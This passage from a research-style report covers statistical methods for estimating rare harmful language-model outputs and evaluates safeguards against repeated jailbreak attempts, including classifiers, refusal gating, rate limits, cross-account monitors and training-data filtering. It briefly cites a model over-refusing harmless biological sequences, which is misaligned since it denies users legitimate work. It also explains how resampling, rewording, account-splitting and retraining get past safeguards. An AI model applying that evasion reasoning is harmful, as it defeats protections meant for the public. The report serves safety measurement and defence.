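where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. The fraction is the chance that k draws, picked at random from the n, include no success. Any k of the n draws are themselves an ordinary sample of size k, so the estimate is correct on average. With 2 successes in 200 draws and k = 50, the fraction is (150 × 149)/(200 × 199), or 0.56, and the estimate is 44%.

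Putting the observed rate of 0.01 into 1 − (1 − p)^50 gives only 39%. This simpler estimate is too low on average, because underestimating the rate lowers it by more than overestimating the rate by the same amount raises it.

An estimate that is correct on average can still be far off in a single case. Two successes in 200 draws are compatible, at 95% confidence, with any p between about 0.0012 and 0.036, which puts coverage at k = 50 anywhere between 6% and 84%. Chen and colleagues averaged over 164 problems, which evens out much of this noise. For rare behaviours, the formula is also limited because it cannot estimate coverage beyond k = n and gives exactly zero for every k when a test has no successes. In that case, the tester should report the upper limit instead.

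Chen and colleagues also found that the best temperature depends on the number of draws. For one of their models, it was 0.2 for a single draw and 0.8 for 100, because more varied answers are more likely to include a correct one. Testing at the best temperature for a single draw can therefore understate what a persistent user would obtain.

### Extrapolating from the riskiest requests

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) measures how likely each request is to produce the behaviour, then uses the largest of these probabilities to predict how large they would get across a much larger set of requests. SABER, by contrast, predicts the result of more attempts at the same requests.

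In most of their experiments they calculate p instead of sampling. They choose a sentence that contains the dangerous information and calculate its probability from the model's token probabilities, as Hayes and colleagues did with memorised passages. A probability of one in a billion takes no more work to calculate this way than one in ten, and nobody needs to have seen the model write the sentence.

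Each probability is then converted into a score,

ψ = −ln(−ln p).

The score is −2.63 for p = 0.000001, −1.93 for p = 0.001 and 0.37 for p = 0.5. It can take any value on the number line, so an extrapolated score always converts back to a probability between 0 and 1. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest of many random quantities, suggests that for many distributions the share S(ψ) of requests scoring above ψ eventually follows

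ln S(ψ) = aψ + b,

where a is negative. Jones and colleagues fit this straight line to the ten highest scores in the test. Setting S(ψ) to 1/n then gives the score that one request in n should exceed:

ψ(n) = −(ln n + b)/a.

Converted back, this makes −ln p for the one-in-n request a power law in n, the same form that Hughes and colleagues fitted to success rates over repeated attempts. Suppose that one request in 100 has a p of at least 10^−6 and one in 1,000 has a p of at least 10^−4. Then −ln p shrinks by a third with every tenfold increase in n. One request in 10,000 should have a p of at least about 0.002, and one in 100,000 should have a p of at least about 0.017, or one success in 60 draws.

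Jones and colleagues use these values to forecast the highest p among n future requests, the share of requests whose p exceeds some threshold, and the chance that at least one of n requests, each sent once, produces the behaviour. That last chance can be high even if p is low for every request. For example, if a million requests each have p = 0.000001, the chance that at least one produces the behaviour is 63%.

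### How good the forecasts were

For the main tests, a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet without refusal training wrote 100,000 requests about each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. The researchers measured how two Claude models and their base versions responded. When they used 900 requests to forecast the highest p among 90,000, the forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value in 86% of cases.

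Across all combinations of test size and forecast size, 72% of forecasts were within a factor of ten. The average error was 1.7 powers of ten, so the other 28% must have missed by at least 3.5 powers of ten on average.

A simpler model, which assumes that all the scores follow a normal distribution, had an average error of 2.4 powers of ten. It underestimated the true value 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the straight-line method. An unbiased method would underestimate about half the time, so the straight-line method tends somewhat to overestimate, which is the better kind of error in a safety test.

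A fixed sentence is only one of many ways to give the same information, so as a check, Jones and colleagues drew 100 or 500 answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku to each of 10,000 requests and counted those that contained a telling keyword. The forecasts of the highest p were off by an average of only 0.17 orders of magnitude, and 75% of them were right about whether it would exceed 0.5. But a request with no successes has a measured p of zero and no finite score. This version of the method needs ten requests that have already produced the behaviour, so it can forecast the highest p but not whether an unseen behaviour exists.

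The most important assumption is that future requests will resemble the tested ones. This was true in the experiments because the same model wrote both sets. Jones and colleagues suggest drawing test requests from records of past use or a small trial release, but people find new uses for a model, and an attacker who learns from each refusal will move away from the tested requests.

The line can also miss a change in the tail. If one request in 5,000 is of an unusual and much riskier type, a test of 900 requests has an 84% chance of containing none. The forecasts also covered sets of requests at most about 1,000 times larger than the test, while popular services handle billions of requests a day.

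### Making a rare event common

Jones and colleagues proposed importance sampling as a way to measure, with fewer samples, the total probability of all harmful answers to a request. The method draws from a different distribution in which the behaviour is common, and counts each success as P/Q instead of 1, where P is its probability under the original model and Q its probability under the distribution used. Suppose harmful answers have a total probability of 0.0001, so 500 draws from the original model would probably contain none. If an altered copy of the model makes each harmful answer 5,000 times likelier, about 250 of 500 draws from the copy will be harmful. Each counts as 1/5,000, so they add up to 0.05, and dividing by 500 gives the original probability of 0.0001.

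In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) tested ways to estimate how often language models with one to four layers, given random inputs, rank a particular token as most likely. They established the true rates, between one in a billion and one in 100,000, with about 4.3 billion inputs, and allowed each estimation method only 65,536. Importance sampling gave the best estimates. In their setup, the inputs are random and the model always outputs its most likely token.

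In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026), Angell, Singhal and colleagues estimate the probability that a model's randomly sampled answer to a fixed request is harmful. They sample from an altered copy of the model, whose activations are steered away from refusal, and can switch back to the original after the first few tokens. Their estimates matched those from 10,000 ordinary samples of the original model while using 10 to 20 times fewer samples.

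Their plain draws are informative in themselves. They sent each of 313 harmful requests 10,000 times, word for word, at temperature 1.

| Model | Harmful answer under greedy decoding | At least one harmful answer in 10,000 draws |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

With 10,000 draws per request, the automatic judge had many chances to flag a harmless answer by mistake, so its errors may explain part of these figures.

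The estimates also show that a result for one wording is a poor guide to the result for another. Angell and colleagues had another model write 25 ordinary rewordings of each request, none intended to get past safeguards. For one request about spreading xenophobia, Llama-3.1-8B's estimated p was about one in eight million with the original wording and 28% with the most effective rewording. A test of only the original wording could have drawn a million samples without finding the behaviour.

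In *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) train the altered copy by changing its weights. This needs no examples of the behaviour, only a smooth signal to guide the training. They tested more than 300 events on GPT-2 Small and a Gemma 2 model with 2.6 billion parameters, some with probabilities as low as one in a billion. When the event was a particular token appearing with a probability below 10^−7, their method was on average over 800 times as efficient as plain sampling, even with training included. With 128 draws per estimate on GPT-2, 95% of estimates were typically within a factor of about 16 of the true probability. They chose events whose true probability they could establish independently. This is rarely possible for harmful behaviour, so the method's accuracy there is harder to know.

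If half of the original model's harmful probability lies in answers that the altered copy almost never writes, importance sampling will usually give an estimate of about half the true value. Nothing in the sample will show the error, and more draws may not reveal it. In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) avoid using an altered copy by drawing only from the original model. They pause the answers partway, copy the promising ones, drop some of the others, and adjust the weights to compensate.

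Suppose 95 of 100 partial answers have begun to refuse and five have not. The method might continue with 50 of each kind, weighting each refusal 0.019 and each of the others 0.001. The two groups then still carry 95% and 5% of the total weight. Adding up the weights of the answers that end in the behaviour gives an estimate that is correct on average, even if the promising answers were chosen badly. If evaluators later widen their definition of harm, they can score the same answers again.

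The measured gains are modest so far. On one prompt, a small story-writing model produced toxic text about once in 80,000 draws. The best versions of the new method were about twice as efficient as plain sampling, but single estimates still varied by more than the probability itself. Their average over 40 runs was within about 4% of the reference value, compared with 35% for Angell and colleagues' method. However, the reference value is based on only 13 toxic outputs in about a million draws, so it is uncertain by more than a quarter. On three types of harmful request to Llama-3.1-8B, the new method's average estimates were off by 14% to 26%, compared with 31% to 129% for Angell and colleagues' method.

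### Estimating without an example

All these sampling methods estimate the behaviour's probability as zero unless they produce it at least once. Wu and Hilton give the example of a model that outputs a cryptographic hash of its input, a scrambled code that nobody can reverse. Finding an input that produces a chosen code is practically impossible, but the probability of each code is easy to calculate if one treats the codes as random.

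One of the methods they tried on their small models uses a similar shortcut. It splits the model's final internal state into two parts and combines the first part from one input with the second part from another. With 65,536 inputs, this produces about 4.3 billion artificial states, and the estimate is the share of them that would produce the target token. The method assumes that the two parts are independent, which is only roughly true. It beat plain sampling but not importance sampling.

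Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, found that this shortcut tends to overestimate rare events. Their method moves through the possible internal states in stages, each closer to the target. It often did better when the error measure penalised overestimates and underestimates equally, but the older shortcut could do better when the measure penalised underestimates much more. Wu and Hilton's measure penalises underestimates more, with a penalty of 6.7 for an estimate ten times too low, 1.4 for one ten times too high, and an infinite penalty for an estimate of zero. That seems right for a behaviour that must not happen even once.

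*Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026), which borrows methods from statistical physics, describes the field as still at an early stage. Most of the newer methods need the model's weights or internal states. An outside tester who can only send requests and read answers has to rely on plain random sampling and the 3/n limit.

### What a report on repeated attempts should contain

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Best Practice* (2026), from a group of nine countries and the European Union, recommends that evaluators document the temperature and truncation settings, the number of trials per item, how they combine the trials (such as pass@k or an average) and whether safeguards were on. It also recommends reporting a measure of uncertainty, such as the standard error. But if the behaviour never appears in the trials, the usual standard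 error is zero, which would make the result look perfectly certain, so evaluators need an upper confidence limit instead. The guidance does not cover tests of safeguards or of how a model is inclined to behave, where withheld behaviour matters most.

In January 2026, NIST in the United States published *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, a draft of voluntary guidance on the same kind of testing. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) is also voluntary, and developers can use it to comply with the EU AI Act. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), developers who sign the code must use elicitation methods that match what potential misusers could do, for example by adapting computing power and rate limits.

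The code sets no number of attempts, but its principle implies that if a misuser could realistically make 10,000 attempts, a test should support a conclusion about 10,000 attempts. The Future of Life Institute notes that published evaluations of chemical, biological and similar risks include pass@5 results. Five attempts are reasonable for a skill that a model shows freely, but they would reveal a behaviour that has a 1% chance of appearing on each attempt only about 5% of the time.

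Suppose a test finds no successes in 10,000 draws, with 100 draws on each of 100 random rewordings of one request. A useful report might give those numbers and state that the draws were made at temperature 1 without truncation, that the provider's filters were on, and that the program used to judge the outputs recognised 45 of 50 known examples. If the program detects 90% of real successes, the upper limit on the average probability of success per draw across these 100 rewordings is 3/(10,000 × 0.9), or about 0.033%. For any single rewording, the limit is about 3.3%.

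Neither limit applies to new rewordings. If 3% of all possible rewordings worked every time, a random set of 100 would miss all the working ones about 5% of the time, yet a user who tried 1,000 new rewordings would almost certainly succeed. Drawing once from each of 10,000 random rewordings would take the same number of draws, and the 0.033% limit would then apply to the average success rate across all possible rewordings, including new ones.

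## How far can restrictions on outputs be relied on?

Sampling works only if the single-sample probability p is large enough, the draws vary, the selector is competent and there are enough attempts. Providers have little control over the selector, but they can influence the other three conditions. Most of their restrictions increase the number of draws needed to get an answer. A few prevent sampling from recovering the answer at all, at least for some requests.

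### Keeping refusals at high temperature

Stronger refusal training lowers the chance that any single sample complies, and in two small open models it made sampling with varied prompts fail on most requests. But a high temperature counteracts this training by making the model less likely to choose the words that open a refusal.

*Refusal-Gated Decoding* (Howard, Su and colleagues, 2026) proposes a remedy that leaves the model unchanged. For every request, the software first generates an answer greedily, comparing it after each token with a list of the model's usual refusal openings. As soon as the text stops matching, the software discards it and samples an answer at the usual high temperature. If the text keeps matching to the end, the user receives the greedy refusal. The check is quick because refusals are uniform. On one set of harmful requests, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct began 87 of its 91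 refusals with "I'm sorry, but I".

The researchers tested seven open models on 2,650 prompts. At a temperature of 2, ordinary sampling preserved 91.9% of the refusals that greedy decoding would have given, and the gate raised this to 98.3%. The gate makes a larger difference when a user asks repeatedly. In ten ordinary draws, 14.5% to 38.2% of the refused prompts, depending on the model, produced at least one coherent answer other than a refusal, compared with 1.5% to 11.9% with the gate. For prompts that the model answers anyway, the gate increased the typical delay by only 2% to 4%.

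The gate does not lower p evenly. If it recognises the refusal, every repeat of that prompt returns the same refusal and p is zero. If it misses the refusal, sampling goes on as before. It missed 2.5% of the refusals by Llama-3.1-8B and 20.3% of those by Qwen2.5-7B. These figures are therefore rough ceilings on the share of refused prompts that plain resampling could ever turn into answers. (Rounding errors during greedy decoding may raise them a little.)

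Howard and colleagues point out that the gate adds no protection where the model already complies under greedy decoding. Against varied wording, the gate should therefore do about as well as setting the temperature to 0, and 10,000 varied attempts kept most of their success at that setting.

### What a filter adds on paper

A filter outside the model multiplies p, the chance that one draw gives a withheld answer, by the share of withheld answers it misses. If p is 0.003 for the model alone and the filter independently misses 1% of these answers, p falls to 0.00003 for the deployed system, and the number of draws needed for an even chance of success rises from 231 to about 23,100. At one cent per draw, the cost rises from $2.31 to about $231. A second independent filter of the same quality would raise it to about $23,100.

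The weak assumption here is that the filter's misses are independent, because a filter that judges content will tend to treat similar answers alike. A filter that blocks every answer to 99 requests out of 100 and lets through every answer to the hundredth also misses 1% on average, and a short test can hardly distinguish it from one whose misses are independent. With 231 draws per request, users succeed on 0.7% of requests if misses are independent and 0.5% with the other filter. With 23,100 draws, the rates are 50% and 1%.

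The second filter protects most requests completely, but anyone who finds its gap can reuse it. Each further answer of that kind then takes 333 draws on average instead of 33,333. The gap may also be a way of phrasing requests rather than a topic, in which case it can work for other requests too.

Adding filters helps less if they miss the same outputs. If a second filter misses half of what the first one misses, an attacker needs only twice as many samples on average. The model and the filter may also fail on the same requests, since wording that hides a request's purpose from one may hide it from the other.

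### Screening the prompts

*Defense Against the Dark Prompts* (Armstrong, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) tested a filter against the random rewording that Hughes and colleagues had used. Each prompt first goes to a separate model, which judges several times whether the prompt is dangerous or tries to get round the safeguards. Each "yes" adds two points, each "no" subtracts one, and a positive total blocks the prompt. Two "yes" verdicts out of five are therefore enough to block it.

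With Claude 3.5 Sonnet as the judge, the filter blocked all 1,045 of the successful prompts that Hughes and colleagues had published, and 999 of 1,000 prompts that had worked on Llama 3 8B in a new run. With Llama 3 8B as the judge, it blocked 998 of those 1,000, although the same model had complied with all of them when answering. This suggests that a model's failure in one role doesn't imply failure in the other, at least under random rewording. According to Armstrong and colleagues, an attacker's two aims conflict, because a prompt must be clear enough for the main model to answer and obscure enough for the judge to pass.

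They expect the filter to multiply the number of attempts this kind of attack needs by about 500, without changing the exponent of the power law. On the curve for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 10,000 attempts with the filter would be as likely to succeed as 20 without it, and the success rate would fall from 78% to about 25%.

That forecast assumes a constant miss rate, but the reported misses are not spread evenly. The Claude judge let through seven of 4,635 reworded prompts. Five of the seven were versions of two of the 159 original requests, one for racist abuse and one for a pornographic story. The filter may therefore be much better than the forecast implies for most requests and much worse for a few. The prompts were also random, so the test does not show how well the filter would block prompts adapted to it.

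The Claude judge blocked none of 250 ordinary prompts and the Llama judge blocked one. But with no false alarms in 250 prompts, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as 1.2%, which would be a serious nuisance in a large service.

### Classifiers in commercial systems

In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) report Anthropic's more extensive tests of its own filters. They trained one classifier to judge prompts and another to judge answers, using examples that a language model wrote from a list of permitted and forbidden topics. The answer classifier updates its judgment at every token and can stop an answer partway. With both classifiers, the system refused over 95% of attempts to extract information about chemical weapons, up from 14% without them. The classifiers increased computing by 23.7% and led to refusals on an additional 0.38% of ordinary traffic.

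Anthropic had tested an earlier, stricter version against people who adapted their methods. It invited 405 participants and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, meaning a way of asking that reliably works on most questions in a field. In more than 3,000 hours, no participant got answers to all ten test questions that were at least half as detailed as an unprotected model's, though some extracted harmful information. Anthropic traced one apparent success to a programming error that released up to 128 more tokens after the classifier had flagged an answer.

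Answers in coded language can look harmless when a classifier checks them without the prompt. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) therefore introduced a classifier that checks both together, then looked for ways to reduce the computation it needed. Their final system starts with a probe, a simple calculation on numbers the model has already computed internally. The probe passes about 5.5% of traffic to a larger classifier, and the system combines the two scores.

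In the table, a serious bypass is a method that got the model to answer more than five of eight test questions in at least half as much detail as an unprotected model would. The table lists the computing power used relative to the first system.

| System | Serious bypasses | Attempts | Ordinary traffic refused | Computing cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and answer classifiers | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% | 100% |
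| One classifier reading both | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% | 150% |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% | 27.8% |
| Probe, then a classifier | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% | 3.5% |

The cost saving is clear, but the security gain is less certain. At the first system's rate, 198,000 attempts would have produced 3.7 serious bypasses on average, and there would be one or none about 12% of the time by chance. The attempts were also not independent, because the testers learned from their failures.

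Cunningham and colleagues provide direct evidence on independence. On about 7,000 attempts by human testers, the scores of the probe and a text classifier agreed less than those of two text classifiers. The first pair also stopped more attacks when combined than the second did. Filters that use different kinds of evidence therefore seem to come closer to the independence assumed in the ideal calculation.

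Evading a filter can also make a model's answers less accurate. Two methods that got past the older classifiers reduced Claude Opus 4's score on a set of hard science questions from 74.2% to 32.3% with one method and 49% with the other. Someone who uses such methods gets more wrong answers and needs to be better at telling which answers are right.

None of these systems has proved unbreakable. Cunningham and colleagues report that experts outside the bounty programme used automated tools and substantial effort to find universal jailbreaks for the third system in the table. In February 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) announced an automated method that produces universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems.

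False alarms can also burden particular users heavily even when the average rate is low. *BioFirewall* (2026) had Claude Sonnet 5 screen biological sequences for hazards, and the model refused to assess 83% of the toxins and 38% of the harmless sequences. In *The safety penalty*, Bianco (2026) complains that increasingly restrictive models hamper security teams responding to an attack, and that attackers face no such limits.

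### Taking away the variety

Greedy decoding or reusing stored replies makes plain resampling useless, but it also takes away the variety that helps honest users write stories and solve programming problems that take several tries.

Giving a fixed answer to each prompt does not stop users from varying the prompt. It also makes a successful prompt more useful, because one person could find it and pass it on to others.

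The system could reduce the variation in prompts by rewriting each one before it reaches the model. Armstrong and colleagues suggest translating the prompt into another language and back, but they do not report testing this. If translation removed random misspellings and capital letters, thousands of versions of a request might be reduced to a few dozen, and 10,000 attempts would be no more useful than those few dozen. Changes to the meaning or framing of a request would presumably remain.

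### Limiting the attempts

Rate limits work best in combination with a filter. With a limit of 100 attempts a day, a user needs 2.3 days for an even chance of success if p = 0.003, and 231 days if a filter lowers p to 0.00003. But somebody with 50 accounts could cut the 231 days to less than five.

Closing accounts can be more effective than slowing them down, because each blocked answer leaves a record. Suppose again that the filter independently misses 1% of withheld answers, and that the provider closes an account after ten blocked answers. The chance that a withheld answer gets through before the account is closed is 1 − 0.99^10, or 9.6%, whatever the value of p. Closing the account after three blocked answers reduces the chance to 3%. But if the filter wrongly blocks 0.05% of ordinary requests, an honest customer who sends 20,000 requests will also have about ten blocked. A provider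 would therefore need to look at how quickly the blocks accumulate, or have people review them.

*Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation Against Covert Adversaries* (2025) describes defences that assess a user's history of requests and answers as a whole instead of one at a time. These defences need a stable identity to link the history to, and the paper notes that attackers may try to evade them by changing accounts.

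A monitor can instead compare conversations across accounts. Brown, Bhargav and colleagues (2026), in *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks*, built one that gives each conversation a suspicion score and groups conversations with similar content. When enough suspicion has built up in a group, a language model reads the related conversations together and decides whether to refuse the latest request.

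The researchers tested the new monitor on simulated traffic in which an attacker had split hacking tasks into innocent-looking pieces across many accounts. A monitor that read each conversation separately caught only about 20% of these attacks at modest false-alarm rates. The new monitor detected attacks about 30% earlier and caused almost no delay for about 99% of traffic. But its advantage narrowed as ordinary traffic grew, which matters because attackers are presumably a tiny minority on a commercial service.

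Repeating one request should be easier to notice than splitting a task because the versions resemble each other. During a two-month exercise, testers trying to beat the monitor reused variants of their prompts across accounts, and this reuse let the monitor catch ordinary jailbreaks. The monitor discards exact duplicates before adding up suspicion, so a provider would have to count word-for-word repeats separately.

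All such monitoring requires somebody to keep the conversations, which some business customers do not allow. In November 2026, Anthropic began a public test of a system for these customers. *Anthropic Expands Enterprise Safeguards for Detecting AI Misuse* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that the system looks for misuse spread across many requests while the conversations stay in the customer's own cloud.

### Leaving the knowledge out

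Sampling can't recover what a model never learned, except by lucky guesses. Further training may not remove what a model has already learned. RULE, for example, seems to have taught a model to avoid certain answers rather than forget them. The alternative is to remove the relevant documents from the data before training begins.

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters on text from which they had removed material related to biological threats. They used a keyword list to find suspicious documents. In one version, they removed all of these, between 8% and 9% of the total. In another, they used a small classifier to review some of them and restored the harmless ones. Filtering took less than 1% of the computing used for training, and the models did as well on unrelated tests as one trained on unfiltered text.

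One of the tests is particularly informative about sampling because, unlike a greedy test, it would usually detect a correct answer that had merely become second most likely. The researchers calculated the probability the model assigned to each possible answer to a question, without showing it the alternatives. The filtered models ranked the correct answer no better than chance. However, the researchers did not draw thousands of answers, so they did not measure how rarely a correct one would appear.

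The filtered models' ignorance also withstood up to 10,000 steps of further training on about 300 million tokens of relevant text, whereas a few hundred steps can undo most other safeguards. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, still estimate the computing cost of the longer training at under $100, provided that suitable text is available. O'Brien and colleagues expect the text to be harder to obtain than the computing, and note that the relatively harmless research dataset and its companion tests cost over $200,000 to make.

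Maiwald and colleagues ran a similar experiment on protein models with up to 3 billion parameters, which they trained without viral sequences. Filtering reduced performance on viral proteins, more so in larger models, and barely affected performance on other proteins. But training on the missing sequences restored the lost ability for at most about $80. GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* accordingly describes filtering in open biological models as a way to slow or deter adversaries rather than block them. This low cost matters for models that anyone can download and retrain, but a person who can only send prompts to a deployed system cannot retrain it.

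However, such a person may be able to supply the missing information. When O'Brien and colleagues put a passage containing the answer into the prompt, the filtered models used it about as well as the unfiltered one. Circuit breaking, which disrupts the model's processing of dangerous topics, prevented this, but no combination of defences withstood further training combined with supplied passages. A commercial provider could even benefit from a model's ability to use supplied text, by giving trusted customers access to a database of sensitive material and withholding it from everyone else.

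Filtering training data is also better at removing knowledge than at preventing behaviour, because a model needs particular facts to describe a laboratory method but not to be abusive. O'Brien and colleagues cite studies in which models trained without toxic text were sometimes easier to prompt into harmful answers. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026), which studies removing single tokens instead of whole documents, finds that filtering becomes more effective as models grow. But the paper calls filtering a blunt instrument, because it removes whatever is related to a dangerous ability, and advises against using it as the only safeguard.

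### Is a higher cost enough?

For severe harms, a restriction that only makes a capability harder to recover is arguably inadequate, because a single success may be enough and many people may try. If each of 5,000 determined people has a one-in-a-thousand chance of getting what they need, the chance that at least one succeeds is over 99%. The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* reports that testers could bypass every system they examined. Once somebody automates a bypass, the next person may need almost no effort to use it.

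The argument for relying on output restrictions is that security ordinarily means making success difficult enough. A thief guessing a bank card's four-digit code has a 0.01% chance with each guess, and would eventually succeed if the machine allowed unlimited guesses. With three guesses, the thief's chance is 0.03%, which banks accept. The same UK announcement reports that the time experts needed to find a universal jailbreak rose about 40-fold between generations of models, from minutes to several hours.

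Sharma and colleagues add that the most feared kind of misuse, in which someone without training carries out a complex scientific process, requires detailed and correct help with most of the steps rather than one lucky answer. Such a person also cannot tell which answers are wrong. If ten steps each depend on an answer that is right 90% of the time, all ten answers are right only about 35% of the time.

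This reply is persuasive for long processes that the user cannot check, but much weaker for a program that breaks into a computer, because the attacker can test it. The comparison with the bank card also depends on the limit of three guesses per card. A thief with thousands of stolen cards would expect to guess the PIN for some of them, and an AI provider faces much the same problem if it cannot tell whether a thousand accounts belong to one person.

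A safeguard that holds for a few weeks may be good enough if the provider repairs it faster than people find new gaps. A provider that notices a bypass after a few hours can retrain its classifier and close the accounts involved. Nobody can do this for a model whose weights are public, because its users can switch off the filters, choose the temperature and draw as many answers as their computers allow. The only remaining protections are the refusal training and the developer's choice to leave some material out of the training data.
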